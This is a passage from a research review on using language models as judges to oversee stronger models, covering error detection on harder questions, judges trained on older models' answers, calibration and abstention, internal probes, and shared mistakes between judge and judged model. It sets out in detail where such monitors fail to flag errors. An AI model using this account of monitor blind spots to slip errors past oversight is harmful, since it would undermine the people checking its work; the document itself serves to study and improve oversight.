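Harder questions affect judging differently from stronger models. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty, judges were less likely to accept correct answers to harder ones, while error detection showed no clear trend.

This seems to be because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents with probability 1/3, because Bob chooses from six balls and two of them are the colour that Alice moved. When GPT-4o judged a correct solution, it agreed that two of the six balls were favourable but gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

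Zhou and colleagues looked for such mistakes in a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts. When GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, an automated check found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution 39.1% of the time. The other rejections must have had other causes, or involved mistakes that the check missed.

A judge that relies entirely on its own answer can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has k options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. If the judge's and the model's wrong choices are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when both have picked the same option, so

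error detection rate = 1 − 1/(k − 1).

With three options, the judge rejects half of the wrong answers and all of the correct ones, so its acceptance rate and error detection rate average 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With ten options, the average is 44%. Zhou and colleagues found averages below 50% on the hardest language reasoning questions, some of which have only three options. If the judge and the model tend to make the same mistakes, as a later section discusses, error detection will be lower than the formula gives.

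*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found that a judge's performance changes significantly depending on whether it can answer the question itself, according to Zhou and colleagues' summary. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested a similar idea with pairs of answers from a small model, one written with a user's feedback and one without. A larger model had to pick the better answer, which the researchers assumed was the one written with feedback. The larger model was 15.5 points less accurate on questions where it couldn't improve its own answer without feedback.

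These results matter when a stronger model leads people to ask harder questions. The judge may then reject more correct answers because the questions are harder, and miss more errors because the model is better. These changes have opposite effects on the judge's acceptance rate, so the rate could stay about the same while the judge makes more of both kinds of mistake.

### Why a larger judge helped little

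The obvious remedy is a more capable judge. Zhou and colleagues found that, across all the questions, models that solved more problems were also better judges. The relationship was nearly linear, but it depended on how hard the questions were.

Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the hard maths problems and Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%, but as judges both scored about 0.7 on the average of the two rates. Zhou and colleagues suggest that being better at solving problems improves judging only once a model solves them quite reliably, and that even the best models here didn't reach that level. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were consistently better judges.

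Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their scores as judges on those problems still differed by about 0.1. Finding a subtle flaw in someone else's solution to such a problem seems to take more than being able to solve it.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a stronger judge's advantage shrank as the judged models improved. They compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and both judges missed more errors when the judged model was stronger. On the strongest model's answers to language reasoning questions, both caught fewer than half of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o still had a slightly higher average score because it accepted more of the correct answers.

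Better judges may still help. None of the judges in this comparison was far more capable than the strongest judged models, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges with a large lead. In Li and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, GPT-6 clearly beat a cheap commercial judge when the judge had to work out the answer. But Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a somewhat larger judge of the same generation may not be enough.

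### Judges trained on older models' answers

Developers often train a model specifically for judging, and that training may go out of date. Singh and colleagues trained three open models as judges on answers from older, weaker models, then tested the judges on answers from newer, stronger ones. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%.

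Each test case was a pair of answers from the same model, one correct and one wrong, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model wrote which answer. The weaker and stronger test sets used the same questions. The judge saw each pair in both orders and scored a point only if it picked the correct answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

Singh and colleagues trained the judge in three ways. The first taught it to imitate GPT-4o's explanations that had led to right verdicts. The second taught it to prefer those explanations to those that had led to wrong verdicts, and the third combined both methods. The table below shows the combined method's results on maths questions that were not in the training data.

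| Judge and training | Weaker models' answers | Stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no judge training | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on weaker models | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on stronger models | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B, no judge training | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral-8B, trained on weaker models | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Ministral-8B, trained on stronger models | 58.8% | 60.9% |
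| Mistral-24B, no judge training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-24B, trained on weaker models | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-24B, trained on stronger models | 68.5% | 71.1% |

All the judges trained on weaker models' answers were less accurate on stronger models' answers. In maths, accuracy dropped by 0.9 to 6.2 points across the three training methods. On a set of knowledge questions, which Singh and colleagues tested with two of the judges, it dropped by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Training a new judge on stronger models' answers improved accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points in maths and 1.3 to 4.4 points on the knowledge questions. The method that only imitates good explanations gained the least.

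Outdated training can't be the whole explanation, because judges without judge training also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points in maths. The stronger models' answer pairs were apparently harder to judge. But training made up for this in eight of the nine maths comparisons, where judges trained on stronger models' answers did better on those answers than on weaker models' answers. A judge could therefore still learn to recognise signs of the stronger models' mistakes.

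These drops are much smaller than the fall in error detection that Zhou and colleagues measured. The task format may be one reason. A judge that sees a correct and a wrong solution side by side can look for the point where they diverge and must reject one of them, while a judge that sees a single answer has nothing to compare it with and is free to accept it.

Updating an existing judge was less effective than training a new one. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on weaker models' answers and trained them further on stronger models' answers. On the stronger models' maths answers, the Llama judge gained 3.3 points, and the other two gained less than one point.

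A judge's accuracy can fall more when the questions are new than when the models are new. The Mistral-24B judge trained on stronger models' answers scored 81.3% on new answers to questions from its training data, but 71.1% on questions it hadn't seen.

Retraining the judge also requires knowing which of the stronger model's answers are correct. Singh and colleagues could check this because their datasets included the correct answers. An overseer would have no reliable labels for training the new judge on work that no one can check.

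### When the weaker model is right

Overseers often compare a new model's answers with an older model's. A judge making this comparison may favour the more capable model even when that model's answer is wrong. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found this in an early study of eight open models judging maths answers. Each judge saw two answers and had to say whether both, neither or only one was correct.

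The large judges were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were correct, and had the most trouble when both were wrong. When exactly one answer was correct, their accuracy sometimes approached 100% if that answer came from a much more capable model, but was often below 20% if it came from the less capable model.

A judge with no ability to check the mathematics could produce this pattern by guessing which model was better. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly, model B answers 40%, and their mistakes are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is A is

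(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 93%.

A judge that always chose A would therefore be right in 93% of these cases but wrong whenever B had the correct answer. Despite its high average accuracy, it would never help an overseer catch a mistake that the better model made and the weaker one avoided.

Stephan and colleagues suspected that judges recognise the more capable model by its style. They trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' decisions from the answers' words or grammatical patterns, such as the order of nouns and verbs. Most of the classifiers were 70% to 75% accurate. This fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because an answer's wording may also reflect whether the reasoning is sound.

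Stephan and colleagues gained little accuracy by using judges to choose between two models' answers. Only two of the judges improved on the better model alone on average, by 0.3 and 0.9 points. A majority vote among the two models' answers and the judge's own answer worked at least as well on average.

### Ranking models without checking their errors

The same tendency can help even an inaccurate judge rank models correctly. In Stephan and colleagues' tests, the large judges chose the better model's answers more often than the other model's in every pair, and small judges did so in over 90% of pairs.

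*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies this idea to benchmarks that have become too easy. The researchers took questions that the three best models from a six-month period had all answered correctly. A judge compared new models' correct solutions with those of older models, and the researchers used its choices to predict how well the new models would do on harder questions.

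Over 16 new models, the average squared error of these predictions was 0.26, on a scale of ability estimated from which questions each model solves. Assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one gave an error of 1.37. The predictions didn't get worse as the new models got further ahead of the older ones. On coding tasks, the method was also more accurate than that assumption for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

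This is good evidence that judges can detect differences in ability after benchmark scores stop showing them. But the judge saw only correct solutions, so the test doesn't measure error detection. The researchers also measured how far ahead the new models were of older models, not of the judge.

In early 2025, the method badly underestimated the maths ability of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary ones released in the same period. Removing the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, but with so few models that improvement could be chance. A judge may therefore remain accurate as models gradually improve but still misjudge one that works in a new way.

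### False alarms on a stronger agent's work

Evidence from AI agents partly conflicts with the finding that judges accept more of a stronger model's correct work. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), language models supervised agents that handled refunds, product recalls and damage reports for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it with another. It could step in only once per run and didn't know whether the run would succeed.

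The five supervisors included the small open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They intervened unnecessarily in 16 of 90 successful runs (18%) by the strongest agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, and in 5 of 59 successful runs (8%) by weaker agents. If the pattern from Zhou and colleagues' experiment applied here, the false-alarm rate should have been lower for the stronger agent.

The difference may be chance. The 90 cases came from only 18 runs, each watched by five supervisors, and one supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, raised 7 of the 16 false alarms. The agents were also all small models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that judges will always accept a stronger model's correct work more readily, especially in long tasks where a capable agent may take an unexpected route.

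Each supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, and their interventions raised the success rate by 31 to 46 points compared with letting the agent repeat its original action. But all 62 runs came from the weaker agents, so the experiment can't show whether the supervisors would have caught the stronger agent's mistakes.

Canale and Soulis tried to collect such mistakes and found too few. In 210 attempts at 70 tasks, Qwen 3.8 Flash produced only three failures that recurred when it tried the task again, and in all three cases it usually succeeded when the researchers replayed the run. This problem affects any attempt to measure error detection on a strong model. Collecting 100 errors takes about 200 labelled outputs if the model fails 50% of the time, but about 5,000 if it fails 2% of the time.

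## Does a judge's confidence fall where its accuracy falls?

A direct test would have one judge grade several models' answers to the same questions, from the weakest model to the strongest, and record the judge's confidence and accuracy for each model. No published study appears to have done this. Zhou and colleagues varied the judged model but recorded no confidence scores, and studies that record confidence mostly vary the task or the judge.

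The remaining evidence is indirect. The most useful kind compares one judge's confidence on answers from different models. Comparing easy and hard tasks is less informative because the questions change along with the answers, but it can show whether confidence falls with accuracy at all. Comparing weak and strong judges on the same answers shows whether a judge that can't assess them reliably is any less confident than one that can. Studies in which models assess their own answers, or answer questions themselves, are the weakest guide to how a judge would behave.

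### One judge and two models' answers

The closest comparison comes from Li and colleagues' tests of JEV, the cheap commercial judge. Two of the benchmarks they used, JudgeBench and PPE, pair a correct answer with a wrong one. JudgeBench has separate sets of pairs written by GPT-4o and by a Claude model. The table shows JEV's accuracy on these two sets and two others, and how often its confidence was below 0.9.

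| Answer pairs | Number | JEV's accuracy | Confidence below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 92.8% | 24.8% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers | 270 | 81.3% | 64.8% |
| PPE | 400 | 78.2% | 58.5% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers | 170 | 70.9% | 62.9% |

The first two rows show the rise in escalations described earlier. But between GPT-4o's answers and Claude's, JEV's error rate rose from 19% to 29%, while the share of pairs below the threshold hardly changed.

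JEV's confidence was still useful for choosing which pairs to escalate. JEV was wrong on about 49 of the 170 pairs of Claude's answers. When GPT-6 decided the pairs below the threshold, only 11 wrong verdicts remained, so JEV must have escalated at least 38 of its errors. That is more than three quarters of them, compared with 90% on GPT-4o's answers. However, the number of escalations did not show that errors had become more common.

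This comparison is only a rough substitute for the direct test. The two sets don't match question for question, and Li and colleagues didn't rank the two models by ability. The sets are also small enough that chance could hide a rise of about seven points in the escalation rate, though it would rarely produce such a large difference in accuracy.

### What rescaling can repair

A judge's confidence can be too high on average, or it can fail to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Developers can fix the first fault by adjusting the confidence scores, but not the second.

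The usual adjustment is temperature scaling. (This temperature is unrelated to the randomness setting of the same name.) If a judge chooses between two answers with confidence c, its rescaled confidence is

c′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(c / (1 − c)).

Developers pick the temperature T that best fits a set of labelled cases. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and 0.90 becomes 0.75. Every score moves towards 0.5, but the cases stay in the same order when ranked by confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change. If a judge was as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones before rescaling, it still will be afterwards.

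In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) found both faults in CLM, an open model with 8 billion parameters. CLM chooses an answer by comparing numerical representations of the question and the candidates, without writing any text. Nandakishore fitted one temperature on 30% of the cases from six benchmarks and tested it on the rest. The average confidence in the table is CLM's accuracy plus its reported overconfidence.

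| Benchmark | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error after rescaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.549 | 0.784 | 0.032 | 0.587 |
| RewardBench 2, four answers | 0.351 | 0.752 | 0.061 | 0.609 |
| RewardBench 2, pairs | 0.593 | 0.876 | 0.049 | 0.602 |
| RM-Bench | 0.508 | 0.851 | 0.042 | 0.487 |
| JudgeBench | 0.475 | 0.826 | 0.062 | 0.552 |
| HaluEval | 0.581 | 0.835 | 0.060 | 0.495 |

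CLM did no better than chance on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, yet its average confidence was higher there than on RewardBench, where it did slightly better than chance. On HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up content, it gave the same verdict every time.

Before rescaling, CLM's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.235 to 0.401. Rescaling with a temperature of about 20, which turns a confidence of 0.99 between two answers into 0.56, removed most of this gap. But the rescaled scores ranked errors only slightly better than chance on RewardBench and the two versions of RewardBench 2, and not clearly better than chance on the other three.

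Nandakishore then passed CLM's low-confidence cases to a stronger judge, Qwen3-32B, with the threshold set to keep at least 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy in the combined system. This required escalating 92% to 100% of the cases, and escalating the same number at random worked about as well. When confidence is unrelated to whether a verdict is right, the only calibrated score is the judge's overall accuracy, which is the same for every case, so a threshold escalates either all cases or none.

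After the repair, CLM's abstention rate correctly showed that the judge should decide almost nothing. But the repair required correct answers for cases from the same benchmarks, and anyone who has those can measure the judge's accuracy directly. CLM was also never good at these tasks, so its results don't show how confidence changes as a competent judge gradually falls behind.

The right temperature also varies between tasks. Li and colleagues used small sets of labelled cases to fit a separate temperature for JEV on each of three benchmarks. The value for RewardBench was 0.65, which raised confidence. The values for JudgeBench and HaluEval were 2.15 and 4.45, which lowered it. When they applied these values to new cases from the same benchmarks, the probabilities improved on HaluEval but got worse on the other two.

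A well-calibrated model can still be inconsistent in its confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common methods for reducing calibration error left these contradictions unchanged. The 31% figure is for language models in general and may differ for judges.

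### Fourteen judges on the same answers

A judge can struggle to evaluate a model because the model is strong or because the judge is weak. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* provides evidence about weak judges by comparing 14 judge models on the same 350 JudgeBench pairs. It measures confidence using the judge's own statement, ten repeated runs or the judge's probabilities.

The table shows some of the results for stated confidence. Its last column adds the calibration error to the accuracy. The sum is the judge's average confidence if all its miscalibration is overconfidence. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on that average.

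| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 points | 89% |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 points | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 points | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 points | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 points | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 30 points | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 27% | 57 points | 84% |

The 14 judges' accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%, but their implied average confidence was between 82% and 95%, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Weak judges were almost as confident as strong ones on the same answers. Changing how confidence was measured didn't help GPT-4o, whose calibration error was 39 points with stated confidence, 47 with repeated runs and 45 with probabilities.

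Several of the accuracy figures are well below the 50% that random choices between two answers would produce, so the scoring may have been stricter than a simple count of right verdicts. For example, it may have required the judge to be right with the answers shown in both orders, as Singh and colleagues did. If so, part of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from comparing confidence in a single verdict with success on a harder test. That would exaggerate the overconfidence of weak judges most, because they tend to be less consistent.

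The study also keeps the answers fixed and varies the judge. A judge that a model has outgrown may differ from one that was always weak, because it once assessed similar work well. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a judge becomes less confident when the work is beyond its ability.

### Confidence that does carry information

JEV provides the best evidence for confidence thresholds. Li and colleagues pooled 4,850 cases from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval. JEV was right on 55% of the 214 cases where its confidence was below 0.6, and on 98% of the 2,332 cases where its confidence was 1. With a threshold of 0.9, it was right on 94.7% of the cases it kept and 67.7% of those it would have escalated.

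A judge's confidence seems to separate its correct judgments from its errors better on tasks the judge does well. On RewardBench, JEV and GPT-6 were both right about 92.5% of the time, and their AUROCs were similar, at 0.88 and 0.89. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right 93% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.91, while JEV was right 79% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.75, which is still well above chance. On the general responses described earlier, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

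The share of errors that a judge makes with high confidence also matters. On RewardBench, JEV made 21% of its errors with a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 41% for GPT-6 and 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, the shares were 12%, 25% and 68%. GPT-6 made fewer errors than JEV on JudgeBench, but a larger share of them would have escaped escalation.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested whether such results hold for other judges. They used 9,852 cases from six datasets to compare GPT-6 Sol with five "decision models", including JEV, that return only a verdict and its probabilities. Each judge assessed whether a text contained a particular type of fault. The table averages the five decision models' results. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of texts with the fault that a judge flags and the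 share of texts without it that the judge passes.

| Fault | Balanced accuracy | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or invented claims | 77% | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Conflict with a supplied source | 75% | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Contradiction of known facts | 74% | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Self-contradiction | 66% | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Failure to follow instructions | 63% | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The judges were most overconfident on the two types of fault they found hardest, so their confidence didn't fall enough to match their accuracy. They were least accurate on failures to follow instructions, and there their confidence was also worst at separating their correct answers from their errors. It still carried some information, because the AUROC was reliably above 0.5 for every judge and type of fault.

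Escalation helped with the same types of fault. Liu and colleagues passed each leading model's least confident cases to one or two other decision models. This improved balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on the first three types of fault, but by only 0.7 points on failures to follow instructions and not at all on self-contradictions. The other models weren't much better on those low-confidence cases, so part of the problem was that no better model was available.

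Four of the decision models made 10% to 30% of their errors with a confidence of at least 0.9. The fifth, GPT-6 Luna, made 47% of its errors at that level, and GPT-6 Sol made 69%. GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of all its verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9, so if its confidence had carried no information, about 88% of its errors would have been at that level too. The actual share was 69%, so it was somewhat less confident when wrong, but a threshold of 0.9 would still have let through more than two thirds of its errors.

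Differences between datasets explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, while differences between the decision models explained only 15%. A judge's overconfidence therefore depends mostly on what it is judging, which is a reason to expect it to change when the judged model changes. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but their datasets contain responses from many models, including 16 in the set on following instructions. Grouping the confidence scores by the model that wrote each response could partly answer the question.

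### Raters that hardly ever abstain

For many judges, developers offer "abstain" as one of the possible verdicts instead of setting a threshold. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) compared how physicians and language models use this option. Five models filled in the missing term in 3,800 German medical questions. Ten physicians and nine language models then rated the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. The physicians also rated how hard each question was.

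The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest group of questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine language models abstained on at most 0.51% of their 19,000 ratings. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed most with the physicians, never abstained. GPT-5 Nano's rate rose with difficulty, but only from 0.08% to 1.38%. The two smallest models abstained most, on 4.2% and 6.4% of answers, but their rates did not rise steadily as questions got harder.

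Abstaining rarely may have been reasonable, because every rater saw a reference answer, which made the task much easier. On a core set of 200 questions, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus on 87.8% of answers, and individual physicians agreed with their colleagues on 88.3%. But Gemini 3 Flash was wrong by that standard on about one answer in eight, and flagged none of them. Philipp and colleagues didn't test whether either the physicians or the models tended to abstain on the answers that raters were most likely to get wrong.

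The five models that answered the questions ranged in accuracy from 17.8% to 66.0%, so this dataset comes close to what the direct test needs. The study breaks abstentions down by difficulty, not by which model wrote the answer. Regrouping the ratings by model would show whether raters abstained more on the better models' answers to the same questions. The result would be most informative for the few raters that abstained regularly, since the abstention rate of a rater that never abstains can't rise as its accuracy falls. Each rater also saw all five answers at once, so a good answer may have influenced how it rated the others.

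A model may also fail to abstain when no option is right. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 questions about which legal ruling fits a passage. When none of the options was correct, the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 removed many of these wrong choices, so the scores contained some information, but finding a threshold that works requires labelled data. The model was answering questions rather than judging answers, so the experiment is only an analogy.

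### Models that judge their own answers

When a model compares two of its own answers, the judge is exactly as capable as the judged model. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this case on 13 models, mostly small open ones, with questions on maths, facts and common sense. Each model wrote two solutions to a question, picked the better one and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. A choice counted as right if it matched the majority verdict of three other language models.

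Across 17,420 choices, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for right choices than for wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Woo and colleagues tested each model on four sets of questions, and in 21 of the 52 combinations of model and question set, the model was on average more confident when it was wrong. Rescaling can't repair this weak link between confidence and accuracy.

An average calibration error can hide overconfidence in many of a model's choices. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the lowest calibration error, 0.199, of the six models that Woo and colleagues compared most closely. About 54% of its choices had a confidence near 0.50 and were right 49% of the time, which is good calibration but no better than guessing. Another 44% had a confidence near 0.985, yet only 58% of them were right. The first group kept the overall error low, but a system that escalated uncertain cases would have accepted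 the second group.

The results may understate how well the models' confidence separates right choices from wrong ones. The two solutions came from the same model, so in many cases they were probably about equally good and neither choice was really right or wrong. The three reference judges agreed unanimously on only 53% to 75% of cases, depending on the dataset. But when Woo and colleagues kept only the unanimous cases, the confidence gap was still just 0.008, and 38% of choices made with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong.

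This is evidence that a judge's confidence can fail almost completely to track its accuracy when the judge and the model it judges are equally capable. It doesn't show that the failure began when the models became too capable for their judges, because the judges and the models changed together. Models may also assess their own work differently from other models' work.

### Reading confidence from inside the judge

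A judge's internal state may contain information about its likely errors that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) extracted some of this information with linear probes, without changing the judge. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates the probability that a verdict is right from the judge's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

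Radharapu and colleagues trained the probes on verdicts whose correctness they knew, using the Brier score as the penalty. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. If verdicts of a certain kind are right with probability q, the expected penalty for predicting p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. Training therefore rewards a probe for matching the true rate of right verdicts, at least on cases like those in its training data.

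They trained probes on cases from PPE and tested them on other PPE cases and on two benchmarks not used in training. On JudgeBench, the calibration error of stated confidence ranged from 0.107 to 0.263 across their six main judges. The probes reduced this error by 37% to 58%, depending on the judge, and needed about a tenth of the computing time of running the judge ten times.

On RewardBench, however, the probes were less well calibrated than stated confidence for most judges. Across the six main judges, calibration errors were 0.067 to 0.190 with probes and 0.007 to 0.078 with stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easier, so the judges were right often enough that their usual high confidence happened to match their accuracy, while the probes were too cautious. The probes' most confident verdicts were more accurate than those from stated confidence, but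 there were fewer of them.

Being too cautious is the safer mistake, since it leads to unnecessary escalations rather than missed errors. But it also means the probes' confidence didn't rise enough when the judges faced easier work. An overseer needs confidence to fall enough when the work gets harder to judge. The JudgeBench results are only partial evidence that it does, because although JudgeBench was new to the probes, its answers came from models of roughly the same generation as those in the training data.

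*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) also found that a small model trained to read judges' internal states gave a better signal for when to abstain than the margin between the possible verdicts in the judge's own output. Better calibration alone doesn't guarantee a better signal for abstaining.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tried to directly improve how verdicts are ranked by confidence. Jung and colleagues' method for setting a threshold, described earlier, works best if agreement with people rises steadily with confidence. Jin and colleagues found that in some ranges, GPT-4's more confident verdicts agreed with people less often, whether confidence was measured from the model's own probabilities or with simulated annotators.

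Their alternative is a small neural network that learns to estimate confidence from the simulated annotators' probabilities. Training uses pairs of cases: case i, where the judge agreed with people, and case j, where it didn't. With confidence estimates Cᵢ and Cⱼ, the network incurs a penalty whenever

Cᵢ < Cⱼ + γ,

so it must place the agreed case above the other by a margin γ. A larger margin separates the cases more clearly but is harder to achieve, so the method adjusts γ during training. Jin and colleagues report that the network ranked cases better than common confidence measures did, and that the judges reached their target level of agreement with people more often.

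They also prove an upper limit on how often the network will order a pair wrongly on new cases. This limit depends on the penalties during training, the network's complexity, the margin and the number of training pairs. But the proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and that may not hold when the model being judged is stronger.

Probes and learned estimators also get their information from the judge. If a judge processes a subtle error in the same way as a correct step, its activations and probabilities won't differ between the two, and more training can't teach the estimator to tell them apart. An experiment like Singh and colleagues' could show how often this happens by training a probe on a judge's verdicts about weaker models' answers, then testing it on stronger models' answers to the same kinds of question.

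## Why can a judge be confident about work beyond its competence?

A judge can be confident in a wrong verdict because it makes the same mistake as the model it judges. If both misread a question in the same way, the model's answer matches the judge's reasoning, so the judge has no reason to doubt it. Whether abstention rates can show that a model has outgrown its judge therefore depends on how often models share mistakes, and on whether they share more of them as they improve.

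### A judge that solves the problem first

Suppose a judge answers every question itself and then compares its answer with the model's. If the answers match, it accepts the output with high confidence. If they differ, it can't tell which is wrong, so its confidence is low and it abstains. This gives four cases:

- If both are right, the answers match and the judge correctly accepts the output.
- If the judge is right and the model is wrong, the answers differ and the judge abstains.
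- If the judge is wrong and the model is right, the answers differ and the judge abstains.
- If both are wrong, the judge abstains when their answers differ and confidently accepts an error when they are the same.

This judge doubts correct answers that it can't reproduce, and it confidently accepts an error only if it has made the same one. Let s be the chance that two wrong answers to a question are the same. Then

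abstention rate = 1 − P(both right) − s × P(both wrong),

and the share of all outputs that are confidently accepted errors is s × P(both wrong).

The table applies this to 100 invented four-option questions, of which the judge can solve 60. An earlier model and a stronger one each solve 57 of those 60. Of the other 40, the earlier model solves 10 and the stronger model 25. If wrong answers fall at random on the three wrong options, s is 1/3. The last column sets s to 60%, the average that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found across pairs drawn from 71 models on a set of four-option questions.

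| Case | Earlier model, s = 1/3 | Stronger model, s = 1/3 | Stronger model, s = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (accepts) | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Judge right, model wrong (abstains) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge wrong, model right (abstains) | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Both wrong, different answers (abstains) | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong, same answer (accepts) | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Abstention rate | 33% | 38% | 34% |
| Share of the model's errors accepted | 30% | 28% | 50% |

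If s stays at 1/3, the abstention rate rises from 33% to 38%, as an overseer would hope. The judge abstains on 15 more correct answers and 10 fewer wrong ones. If s rises to 60%, the abstention rate hardly changes, and the judge confidently accepts half of the stronger model's errors.

Frequent shared mistakes let more errors through, but they hide the model's progress only if they become more frequent as the model improves. If s had been 60% for the earlier model too, the abstention rate would have risen from 25% to 34%.

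The abstention rate also depends on where the model improves. If s stays constant, each newly solved question adds s abstentions on average when the judge can't solve it, and removes one when the judge can. If s is 1/3, it takes three new questions of the first kind to offset one of the second.

Real judges don't always behave this way. A judge whose answer differs from the model's may rely on its own and confidently reject the output, as GPT-4o did with the correct solution to the coloured-ball problem described earlier. The abstention rate then stays low even though the judge is failing. A judge may also read the output before working out its own answer and adopt a mistake it would not have made alone, as GPT-4 seems to have done when it accepted wrong answers to maths problems it could solve.

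### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to adjust for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced such a measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The first step is to calculate how often two models would agree if each drew its answer from the probabilities it gives to the options. For one question, the probability of agreement is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over the options o. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, A.

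The measure then estimates how often the models would agree if they were independent. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that they give to the correct option, and each question has k options, this chance agreement is

C = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The similarity score is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is how often two models agree and C is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. It is 0 when A equals C and 1 when the models always agree. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their score is 0.42.

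Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two benchmarks, the more accurate models were more similar to each other. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler measure, how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 349 models, this rate averaged 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. It was higher for pairs of more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures.

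Both results mostly concern pairs in which both models are more accurate, whereas an outgrown judge stays the same while the model it judges improves. Kim and colleagues' estimates suggest what happens when only the other model improves. For a judge one standard deviation below average accuracy, when the other model's accuracy rises by one standard deviation, agreement on errors rises by about 3 points on the four-option questions but falls by about 1 point on the larger leaderboard. The evidence that more capable models make similar errors therefore doesn't establish that s rises when a model outgrows its judge.

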